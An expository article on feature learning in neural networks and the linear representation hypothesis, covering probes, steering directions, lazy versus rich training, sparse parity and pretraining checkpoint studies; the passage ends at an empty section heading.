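# Feature learning in neural networks and the linear representation of concepts

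## Concepts, activations and linear read-outs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. During training, the network comes to compute intermediate quantities that its builders never specified, such as whether a patch of an image contains an edge or whether a sentence is in French. Researchers call these quantities "features", and they call the change in them during training "feature learning".

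Many familiar concepts are easy to find inside trained networks. For example, multiplying each number that one layer produces by a fixed weight and adding up the results often gives a total that shows whether the text is in French. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes from such cases to the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal numbers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it, because it justifies common tools for inspecting and controlling language models.

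### Layers, weights and training

A network takes in a list of numbers (pixel brightnesses, say, or codes for pieces of text) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes

$$h = \phi(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the incoming list, $W$ is a table of weights called the weight matrix, $b$ is a list of constants and $\phi$ is a simple fixed function. Each row of $W$ produces one weighted sum of the inputs. A common choice of $\phi$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without some such bend, any stack of layers would collapse into a single matrix multiplication. The resulting list $h$ is the layer's activation, and each entry belongs to one neuron. A layer with 4,000 neurons therefore turns every input into a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, which is why people talk about directions.

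Language models and many image models add each layer's output to its input, so that $x$ becomes $x + r(x)$. The running total is called the residual stream. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026) gives a toy example in which rows of one weight matrix test the stream for "Michael", for "Jordan" and for the full name, and a second matrix then adds a vector meaning "plays basketball". At the end of a language model, a matrix called the unembedding scores every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities.

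Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The weights start out random, and the features this produces hardly change in what theorists call lazy training but change substantially in rich training.

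### Reading shape from two neurons

A concept here is a property that a person can name and that an input has, lacks or has to some degree. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and that its later layers can use, whether or not anyone has a name for it. A property can be a concept, a feature or both. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, compares some possible features to the loop counter in a program: a network could depend on such a variable even though nobody would recognize it from inputs and outputs. A concept direction is a vector in activation space along which someone reads or changes a concept. Directions matter more than single neurons because features mostly don't line up with neurons, as Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* explains.

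Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study a very small case, with two binary concepts, shape and colour, and so four kinds of input. Suppose a layer with only two neurons gives them these activations:

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | Exactly one of "square" and "red"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 0 | 2 | no |
| Blue square | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes |
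| Red circle | 0 | −2 | −2 | yes |
| Blue circle | −2 | 0 | −2 | no |

Neither neuron alone is enough to identify the shape, because the first is 0 for both the blue square and the red circle, and the second is 0 for both the red square and the blue circle. But $h_1 + h_2$ is 2 for every square and −2 for every circle. This sum is a linear read-out, or linear probe, with weights (1, 1). The difference $h_1 - h_2$ is a linear read-out of colour.

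Going from circle to square also moves the activation by (2, 2) whether the object is red or blue. The shape directions among red objects and among blue objects therefore have a cosine similarity of 1. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Yang and colleagues call the similarity between these two shape directions the abstraction score.

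No linear read-out can compute the last column, the "exclusive or" of logic, usually written XOR. Suppose the read-out is $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + b$, with a positive total meaning yes. The blue square and the red circle get $2w_2 + b$ and $-2w_2 + b$. Both must be positive, so their sum, $2b$, must be positive. The red square and the blue circle get $2w_1 + b$ and $-2w_1 + b$. Both must be negative, so their sum, which is also $2b$, must be negative. These requirements contradict each other. Geometrically, the two "yes" points and the two "no" points share a midpoint, so no straight line separates them.

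The two numbers identify the input completely, so another layer can make the XOR readable. It computes the absolute value of $h_2$, which takes two ReLU neurons and a sum, and the result is 2 for yes and 0 for no. But with that number as a third coordinate, the step from circle to square is (2, 2, −2) among red objects and (2, 2, 2) among blue ones, and the abstraction score drops from 1 to 1/3. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ still gives the shape perfectly, but a probe fitted on red objects alone will have a worse direction for blue ones. Yang and colleagues approximate the error of such a transfer as $\Phi(-\alpha\lVert u\rVert/2\sigma)$, where $\alpha$ is the abstraction score, $u$ the shape step among blue objects, $\sigma$ the noise along the probe and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, adding the third coordinate raises the error from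 about 8% to about 28%.

Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on move records of the board game Othello, is a similar case. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, which, taken alone, suggests the code is not linear. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then fitted probes for whether a stone was "mine" or "yours" from the standpoint of the player to move, and got 99%. A stone's colour is an XOR-type combination of whose stone it is and whose turn it is. Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on which concept is meant.

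### Three meanings of "linear"

People who call a representation linear may be claiming that it is readable, that it is steerable or that it is additive.

- **Readable:** a weighted sum of the activation predicts the concept.
- **Steerable:** adding a multiple of some vector to the activation, while the model runs, changes the output as a change in the concept should.
- **Additive:** the activation is a sum of vectors, one for each feature present, and a stronger feature contributes a longer vector. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) defines the hypothesis as a weighted sum of this kind.

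In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah calls the two parts of additivity "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". He also separates additivity from the idea that each feature occupies a single dimension, which earlier writing had conflated with it. A feature that needs a plane, such as the day of the week laid out on a circle, can still add to other features and scale with intensity.

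A concept can be readable without being steerable. If all the later weights on the third coordinate above are zero, a probe can still read the XOR from that coordinate, but adding to it doesn't affect the output. Readability doesn't imply additivity either. In the same layer, a weighted sum reads shape without error, although the activation isn't a shape vector plus a colour vector.

Steering can also succeed where reading fails. For example, a later layer might switch the output to French whenever one neuron exceeds 10, even though that neuron stays near 0 on all ordinary text, French or English. Pushing the neuron to 12 would produce French, but its normal values couldn't be used to tell which language a text is in.

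Additivity doesn't guarantee that features can be read out, either. If one feature vector equals the sum of two others, an activation equal to that vector could come from the first feature alone or from the other two together, and no read-out, linear or non-linear, can distinguish the two cases. This ambiguity becomes a serious problem when a layer stores more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore treats linear representation and linear accessibility as separate assumptions, and finds a gap between what linear and non-linear decoders can recover. Additivity also doesn't guarantee that changing a feature will steer the model's output, since later layers may not use that feature.

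Plain addition also loses order. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) consider a small network that reverses sequences. Adding a vector for each digit gives 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 the same total, but the network has to tell them apart. Treating "7 in third place" as a separate feature keeps the representation additive but requires a great many features. Zhang and McCoy prefer to build each such vector systematically from one vector for the digit and one for the position.

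### From word analogies to a definition

Modern work on linear representation began with word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the vectors that a recurrent network, trained to predict text, had assigned to individual words. They found that differences between vectors captured relations between words. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Such famous examples are real, but they are a poor guide to the average relation, and how general the pattern is depends heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one evaluation and under 30% in a larger one.

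Researchers then moved from studying words to studying whole layers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of image networks without letting the probes influence the networks. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into object classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest point they measured. A later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one, so the error fell because later layers represent the information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. Alain and Bengio note that the loss pushes only the last layer towards linear separability, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. A large part of what needs explaining is why this separability increases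 so regularly with depth.

They also found that a network with random, untrained weights cut the probes' error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. A successful read-out therefore doesn't prove that training built the feature. Later researchers devised controls for this and other problems with probes.

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread after Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which described features as directions in activation space. Smith pointed out that this can mean two things. In its strong form the hypothesis says that all the features a network uses are linear directions; in its weak form, that many are. Smith regarded the weak form as well supported and the strong form as speculative. In a later review of the essay he went further, writing that he should have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong. (That hypothesis joins the strong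 form to the assumption that each direction has a single human-readable meaning.)

One clear counterexample would at least refute the strong form. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always say that the feature in question wasn't one of the linear ones. They want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature, data and tolerated error for each claim, and to say whether it concerns what a probe can read or what the model uses. This seems right, although it replaces one general hypothesis with a great many specific ones.

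### Park, Choe and Veitch's two directions

In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch recalls that he first wanted to know whether the linear representation hypothesis was true, but soon began asking what it meant. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give an answer for the last layer of a language model in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a factor that can vary in isolation, and define it by word pairs that differ only in that factor, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. For example, sex and language are causally separable because every combination of the two is possible, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

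In the last layer, the context $x$ produces an activation $\lambda(x)$, and each word $y$ has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$. A concept such as gender has an output-side direction $\bar\gamma$ if differences such as $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman})-\gamma(\text{man})$ all point the same way. It has an input-side direction $\bar\lambda$ if the activations for contexts that differ only in the concept, such as one that opens with "He is" and one that opens with "She is", always differ along the same line.

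The output-side direction serves for reading. When one takes the ratio of two word probabilities, the softmax's normalizing constant cancels:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big) = a\,\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma, \qquad a>0.$$

So a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with $\bar\gamma$ as the weights, gives the log-odds of the female word up to a positive factor. The input-side direction $\bar\lambda$ is used for steering: adding $c\bar\lambda$ to the activation shifts those log-odds by $c\,a\,\bar\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma$, which is positive for positive $c$. For a causally separable concept, such as capitalization, the corresponding product is zero, so the odds for that concept do not change.

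These two directions can look quite different as lists of numbers. In the four-shapes example, if we multiply the first neuron's value by 10 and have the next layer divide it by 10, the network's outputs don't change. But the step from circle to square becomes (20, 2) and the weights that read shape become (0.1, 1), so two vectors that were parallel now have a cosine similarity of about 0.2. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) build on this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, arguing that the hypothesis is a family of claims and that each needs a statement of which changes of coordinates count as harmless.

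Park and colleagues deal with the problem by choosing a suitable inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. They require that causally separable concepts come out perpendicular, and prove that under such a rule the reading direction and the steering direction become one and the same. In practice they use

$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle = \gamma^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma', \qquad \bar\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma,$$

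where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. The derivation assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, and Park and colleagues say openly that they have no principle for picking this rule out of the family that would do.

They tested the scheme on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts that included verb forms, plurals and translations. For 26 of them, the individual word pairs lined up with the direction averaged over the other pairs much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Steering also worked. For the prompt "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word, and adding a larger multiple of the vector pushed "king" out of the top five.

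Park and colleagues also reported that separable concepts are nearly perpendicular, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. In a space of thousands of dimensions, even random vectors are close to perpendicular. This objection doesn't affect the probing and steering results. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) have since extended the definition to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. The larger gap is that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas experimenters tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network.

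Researchers disagree about why training produces such directions, and any explanation has to begin with how features change from their random initialization. One view holds that networks amplify the directions to which their output is most sensitive. Another attributes linearity to the objective of predicting the next word, while a competing view attributes it to the statistics of text, which would shape any model that fits them. Others think the outcome depends on how training unfolds, and so on factors such as the network's depth and the scale of its initial weights. Sceptics doubt there is so much to explain, because they think directions only approximate representations that are often curved or that don't break up into separate features at all.

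## How training builds features

A network with random weights already computes many properties of its input, some of them useful. Alain and Bengio's untrained network, for example, made handwritten digits much easier for a linear probe to classify. Training can therefore succeed in two ways. In lazy training, the random features barely change, and the network learns a good weighted combination of them. In rich training, the features themselves change. Most explanations of why concepts end up as directions assume rich training, so they apply to real networks only if those networks train that way.

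### Lazy training and the tangent kernel

Write $f(x;w)$ for the output of a network with weights $w$ on an input $x$. As long as the weights stay close to their initial values $w_0$,

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The right-hand side is the linearization of the network. It is linear in the weights, like an ordinary linear regression, but it can depend on $x$ in a complicated way. The features in this regression are the entries of the gradient $\nabla_w f(x;w_0)$, each of which is the rate at which the output for $x$ changes with one weight. The random initialization determines these features, and they don't change during training. Training is lazy if the network stays close to its linearization throughout.

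Suppose the output for a training example $x'$ is too low by an amount $e$. With a squared-error loss, one small step of gradient descent moves the weights by $\eta e\nabla_w f(x';w_0)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The output for any other input $x$ then moves by $\eta e K(x,x')$, where

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot\nabla_w f(x';w_0).$$

So $K$ acts as a measure of similarity, and each correction spreads to other inputs in proportion to it. A predictor that works this way with a fixed similarity function is a kernel method. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named $K$ the neural tangent kernel. In a finite network, it starts out random and changes during training. They proved that as all the hidden layers become infinitely wide, $K$ converges to a formula that depends only on the depth, the function $\phi$ and the variance of the initial weights, and that it stays constant throughout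 training. In this limit, each hidden activation changes by a vanishing amount, but there are so many of them that the output can still change a lot.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the real cause is scale and that width matters only through it. They compared how much one step reduces the loss with how much it changes the gradient features, both in relative terms. If the loss falls a long way before the features move noticeably, training is lazy. For a squared-error loss, this is guaranteed when

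$$\kappa=\lVert f(w_0)-y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2f(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert Df(w_0)\rVert^2}\ll 1,$$

where $y$ stands for the targets, and $Df$ and $D^2f$ for the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by a factor $\alpha$ multiplies both derivatives by $\alpha$, so $\kappa$ shrinks like $1/\alpha$, provided the initial output stays near zero. Larger initial weights have the same effect. In a ReLU network with $q$ layers and no constants, doubling every initial weight is equivalent to multiplying the output by $2^q$.

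A network with only two weights illustrates this. Suppose the output is $uvx$ minus its initial value, both weights start at $s$, and the target is $x$. Training must raise $uv$ from $s^2$ to $s^2+1$, and gradient descent keeps the two weights equal throughout. If $s=10$, each weight moves from 10 to about 10.05, and the kernel value $K(1,1)=u^2+v^2$ rises from 200 to 202. If $s=0.1$, each weight grows about tenfold, to about 1.005, and the kernel value grows about a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2.02. Both networks end up computing the same function, but only the one with small initial weights has trained richly.

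Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training could explain why practical networks succeed. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, both in the usual way and with the output multiplied by ten million, which makes a network behave like its linearization.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
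| Wide ResNet, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Random features (earlier work) | – | 84.2% |

Feature learning probably accounts for only a small part of the drop of about 30 points. The linearized networks couldn't fit their training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to numerically ill-conditioned linear problems. A well-designed method with random features, which learns no representation, had already reached 84.2%, so the benefit of feature learning on this task is likely nearer 7 points than 30.

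### Which networks keep learning features as they grow

Practitioners keep making networks wider, and whether width pushes a network into the lazy regime depends on how its output and learning rate are scaled. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, each with an output weight of typical size 1. If the summed output is divided by $\sqrt n$, one gradient step changes each activation by roughly $1/\sqrt n$. The output changes by the sum of $n$ contributions, each of size $1/\sqrt n\times1/\sqrt n$, which comes to about 1. In a wide network, the predictions therefore change appreciably while each neuron barely changes. If the output is instead divided by $n$, and the learning rate is multiplied by $n$ to compensate, each activation and the output both change by about 1. With 10,000 neurons, the typical change in an activation is 0.01 under the first scaling and 1 under the second.

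Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this calculation to deeper networks. They considered every scheme that multiplies the weights, their initial sizes and the learning rate by powers of the width $n$. Some of these schemes diverge as the width grows, and others never change the network's output. Yang and Hu proved that each remaining scheme either learns features in the infinite-width limit or reduces to a kernel method, but never both. The last hidden layer's activations change by about $n^{-r}$ during training, where $r$ depends on the scheme, and the network learns features in the limit only if $r=0$.

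The default scheme in PyTorch, a widely used software library, falls on the kernel side. Its learning rate has to shrink like $1/n$ to keep training stable, which gives $r=1/2$. Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parametrization, or µP, in which every layer changes as much as it can without blowing up. In a kernel limit, pretraining a network and then fitting a new output layer gives the same result as fitting that layer to random features. When Yang and Hu computed the limits for word2vec, a small model that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, the kernel version placed American cities and states essentially at random, whereas the feature-learning version separated them.

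The theorem holds for a fixed number of training steps as the width goes to infinity, so it doesn't show that any particular language model is lazy. Yang and Hu point out that finite networks do learn features under the standard scheme. In a layer of 4,000 neurons, $1/\sqrt n$ is about 0.016, and many changes of that size can add up over a long training run. For finite networks, the regime is a matter of degree. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two regimes by whether the tangent kernel stays relatively static or changes during training.

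### What one large step does

The simplest case with a complete account of the new features is a two-layer network trained on a target that depends on a single hidden direction in the input, so that $y=g(\beta\cdot x)$ for some unit vector $\beta$ and function $g$. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed the first gradient step on the first layer's weights, with the output weights $a_1,\dots,a_N$ held fixed and independent standard normal input coordinates.

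1. At the start the output is close to zero, so the error on each example is roughly $y$ itself.
2. To reduce the loss, the weight vector $w_j$ of neuron $j$ moves along $a_j$ times the average of $y\,\phi'(w_j\cdot x)\,x$ over the examples.
3. Because $w_j$ is random, it is nearly perpendicular to $\beta$, and the slope $\phi'(w_j\cdot x)$ has almost nothing to do with $y$. To a good approximation, one can replace it with its average value, $c$.
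4. The average of $y\,x$ points along $\beta$. Any part of $x$ perpendicular to $\beta$ is independent of $y$ and averages to zero.

Every neuron therefore moves along the same line, and only the distance and sign differ. If $m$ is the average of $y(\beta\cdot x)$, which measures how strong the linear part of the target is, the change in the weight matrix is

$$\Delta W\approx\theta\,a\beta^{\top},\qquad \theta=\eta\,c\,m.$$

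This is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one vector. Ba and colleagues proved that the relative error of the rank-one approximation goes to zero as the amount of data grows. (The formula for $\theta$ itself assumes plentiful data. With less, sampling noise tilts the shared vector away from $\beta$.)

After the update, the layer maps an input $x$ to $W_0x+\theta(\beta\cdot x)a$ before applying $\phi$. The update has therefore added the property $\beta\cdot x$ to the layer as a multiple of one fixed vector, $a$, as an additive representation of a concept requires. But $\beta\cdot x$ was already a weighted sum of the inputs, so the example shows how training amplifies an existing direction. It does not explain how deeper networks find directions for properties that are not linear in the input, such as the language of a text.

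The new term also has to stand out from the random initial weights. Ba and colleagues give a formula for the alignment between $\beta$ and the direction that the updated weights amplify most. With as many neurons as input dimensions and plentiful data, the squared cosine between the two is $1-1/\theta^2$ if $\theta$, which is proportional to the learning rate, is above 1, and zero otherwise. A learning rate that gives $\theta=1$ therefore produces no alignment, while doubling it produces a cosine of 0.87. If the learning rate stays constant as the width $N$ grows, the step improves predictions, but a read-out of the new features can't beat the best linear predictor on the raw input. If the rate grows like $\sqrt N$, the change in the weights is as large as the initial weights, and for some targets one step is enough to beat a broad class of kernel methods.

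Step 4 fails if the target has no linear part. For example, when $y=(\beta\cdot x)^2-1$, the average of $y\,x$ is zero. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, showed that a weaker signal remains because the slope $\phi'(w_j\cdot x)$ is not quite independent of $y$. Up to a constant and smaller corrections, neuron $j$ moves along $a_jHw_j$, where $H$ is the target's average matrix of second derivatives. With only one hidden direction, $Hw_j$ is proportional to $(\beta\cdot w_j)\beta$, so each neuron still moves along $\beta$, by an amount that depends on its initial overlap with $\beta$. In $d$ dimensions that overlap is only about $1/\sqrt d$, and separating the signal from sampling noise takes about $d^2$ examples.

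In Damian and colleagues' procedure, the first training step erases the initial weights. From then on only the output layer trains, using features that depend almost entirely on the hidden directions. For a polynomial of degree $p$ that depends on $r$ hidden directions in a $d$-dimensional input, this takes on the order of $d^2r+dr^p$ examples, whereas the tangent kernel needs about $d^p$. With 100 input dimensions, one hidden direction and degree 4, that is roughly ten thousand examples compared with a hundred million, ignoring constants. In an experiment with 10 dimensions and a target made of a quadratic and a quartic part, their procedure learned both parts, while the tangent kernel and a random-feature model learned only the quadratic part. After pretraining on at least $d^2$ examples, the network could also reuse its features to learn a different polynomial of the same direction from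 a number of examples that doesn't depend on $d$.

This speed-up depends on the target having a quadratic part. Damian and colleagues show that without it, some targets that depend on a single direction need roughly $d^{p/2}$ examples under any gradient-based training. Training uses the quadratic part to find the direction, and the network can then fit the rest of the target along it.

### What a fixed kernel costs on sparse parity

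A sparse parity has no such hints. The input is a string of $d$ random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of $k$ bits that the learner has to identify. With $k=2$ this is the XOR from the previous section, hidden among irrelevant bits. Identifying only some of the $k$ bits gives the learner no feedback. For example, if the label is $x_1x_2x_3$, the guess $x_1x_2x_4$ has two bits right, but its product with the label is $x_3x_4$, which averages to zero.

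This property makes it possible to count what a kernel method needs. After seeing $n$ examples, a kernel predictor is a weighted sum of $n$ functions, one for each training input, and the labels affect only the weights. Its predictions therefore lie in an $n$-dimensional space. There are $\binom dk$ possible parities, and as functions they are all perpendicular to each other with length 1. An $n$-dimensional space can contain, on average, at most a fraction $n/\binom dk$ of the squared length of each. A mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ on every parity therefore requires

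$$n\ge(1-\epsilon)\binom dk,$$

which is the bound in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025). With 50 bits and $k=3$ there are 19,600 parities, so an error of 0.1 takes at least 17,640 examples. By contrast, a few dozen noiseless examples would almost always be enough to find the right triple by trying them all.

Ordinary networks can learn sparse parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on inputs of up to 30 bits, with the number of relevant bits $k$ between 2 and 4. For every kind, they found settings that reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. They also solved the case of 50 bits and $k=3$. In most of these runs, the error stayed near that of a coin flip for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The evidence suggests that the networks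 were not searching at random, since none of a million runs succeeded early and the time to success depended mainly on the initial weights, not on which examples came up. Their analysis shows that the gradient is slightly different on the relevant bits from the beginning, and that training steadily amplifies this difference long before the loss drops.

The advantage of feature learning over kernel methods depends on the input distribution. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, proved that a two-layer network can learn a parity of $k$ out of $d$ bits from about $d^{k-1}$ examples, if each training step uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. For uniformly random bits, this is a useful but modest improvement, reducing the number of examples a kernel method needs by roughly a factor of $d$, ignoring constants and logarithms.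 The advantage is much larger when the input distribution is unbalanced in a way that tilts the gradient towards the relevant bits. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) summarizes a result of Daniely and Malach for such a case, with $k$ growing slowly with the number of bits. Gradient descent reaches a small loss in a polynomial number of steps, whereas every kernel method of polynomial size and norm has a loss of at least 1/3, where always predicting zero gives a loss of 1. Natural data are surely closer to this unbalanced case than to uniformly random bits.

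### Why strong patterns come first

With rich training, a network that has several things to learn tends to learn them one after another. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed this in 2013 for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no bending function $\phi$. Such a network can compute only linear functions of its input, but its training is nonlinear because the layers' weights multiply each other.

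Their analysis splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. A mode pairs one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs, and has a strength $s$. In data about living things, for example, the distinction between animals and plants might form a strong mode, because it predicts many properties at once, while the distinction between birds and fish forms a weaker one. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the initial weights are small and aligned with the modes, each mode grows independently. In a two-layer network, let $u$ and $v$ be the two layers' weights for one mode, starting out equal, and let $a=uv$ be how much of the mode the network has learned so far. Gradient descent then gives

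$$\frac{da}{dt}=(u^2+v^2)(s-a)=2a(s-a).$$

The factor $u^2+v^2$ is the tangent kernel of the two-weight network above. While $a$ is small, it grows exponentially at rate $2s$, so a strong mode takes off long before a weak one. Starting from $a=0.001$, two modes of strength 4 and 1 reach a given share of their final size at these times:

| Mode | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
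| Strength 1 | 2.36 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

The strong mode is almost fully learned before the weak one becomes noticeable. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached less than 1% of its final size. In a single-layer network, the equation would be $da/dt=s-a$, and both modes would be half learned at time 0.69. Large initial weights have a similar effect on the two-layer network, because $u^2+v^2$ then hardly changes and is the same for both modes. Yang and colleagues use exact solutions of this general type to study how concept directions arise.

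Learning in stages can also happen without rich training. Jacot and colleagues showed that a method with a fixed kernel learns some patterns before others, because the error shrinks fastest along the kernel's largest principal components. The kernel and the inputs set these speeds in advance, whereas in the deep linear network the speeds also depend on how strongly each pattern predicts the output.

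### Features across pretraining checkpoints

Several groups have recently tracked the internal features of language models through pretraining, using models whose developers published checkpoints (copies saved at many points during training).

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, examined two models of the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at 19 checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000. They fitted linear probes for 12 properties, including word frequency, part of speech, grammatical relations and types of named entity. At each checkpoint they also measured how strongly the loss responded to small changes in the activations along the directions each probe used. Their measure, Concept Energy, compares this response with what random directions would give, and then subtracts the same quantity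 for a control probe trained on arbitrary labels. (It uses the average gradient outer product, or AGOP, which is central to the view that networks amplify the directions their output depends on.)

Concept Energy began to rise at about step 16 for word frequency and two-word sequences. For grammar and meaning, it mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. For 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, its earliest clear peak came before the steepest rise in the probe's score. This suggests that the loss becomes sensitive to a direction before the concept becomes readable, much as in the theory of the first step.

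However, the result depends on taking the earliest peak, and almost half of the layers' curves have more than one. When Wang and colleagues used the time at which half of the total energy had accumulated, that point came before the rise in the probe's score for only 4 of the 12 properties in either model, coincided with it for 5 and came later for 3. The results seem to support the claim that sensitivity rises early, but not that it reliably rises before the probe's score. There was a clearer delay between improvement in the probes and in the model's behaviour. In the smaller model, probes for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest at about step 300, but the model's own accuracy on subject–verb agreement improved fastest at about step 1,400.

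*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports the order in which concepts appear in OLMo-2 1B, based on 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps. The paper counts a concept as present once its probes reach an average accuracy of 0.70 across the model's 16 layers.

| Concept | First step at 0.70 | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded single words | 1,000 | 0.96 |
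| Sentiment of single adjectives | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral meaning spread over several words | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Whether a sentence is well formed | 6,000 | 0.77 |

It is plausible that models learn single words before combinations, but the fixed threshold exaggerates this order. If chance is 0.50, the probe for well-formed sentences has to cover almost three quarters of the distance from chance to its final accuracy before the feature counts as present, while the probe for moral words has to cover less than half. In Pythia, probes for grammatical number improved fastest within a few hundred steps, so whether "syntax" appears early or late depends on what the probe is trained to detect.

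Probes can find only the concepts that someone thought of in advance. To avoid this limit, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on Pythia checkpoints between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. A crosscoder breaks down the activations of two or three checkpoints into a shared list of features, which shows which features the checkpoints have in common. Early features tended to respond to particular tokens. Many of these faded, and more abstract ones, such as detectors for nouns derived from verbs, replaced them. This replacement continued even after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

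Lee and colleagues describe evidence that a linear map from subjects to objects, such as from countries to their capitals, tends to form when the pairs often occur together in the training text, but fails to form when such pairs are rare. Frequent co-occurrence is also roughly what would make a mode strong in a deep linear network.

These studies test only part of the theory. The Pythia and OLMo-2 models they examine have about a billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. The replacement of features in Pythia is good evidence that pretraining is not strictly lazy. The early rise in sensitivity and the effect of frequency fit the theory but don't test it closely. The checkpoint studies don't check whether the first updates are nearly rank-one, compare a language model with its linearization, or vary the width scaling or the size of the initial weights. They also don't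 directly test mode-by-mode learning, which would mean calculating each pattern's strength from the text in advance and predicting when it will appear. Theorists have done this for word2vec, which is much simpler.

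## The view that networks amplify the directions their output depends on

In Ba and colleagues' analysis, one large gradient step added a single new component to a layer's weights, along the one direction that the target depended on. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed that something similar happens in every layer of a trained network, with each layer learning to stretch its input most along the directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. If they are right, and the output depends on a concept represented along some direction, the layer will amplify its input along that direction relative to other directions, and a linear read-out should find the concept easily.

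### Sensitivity and stretching

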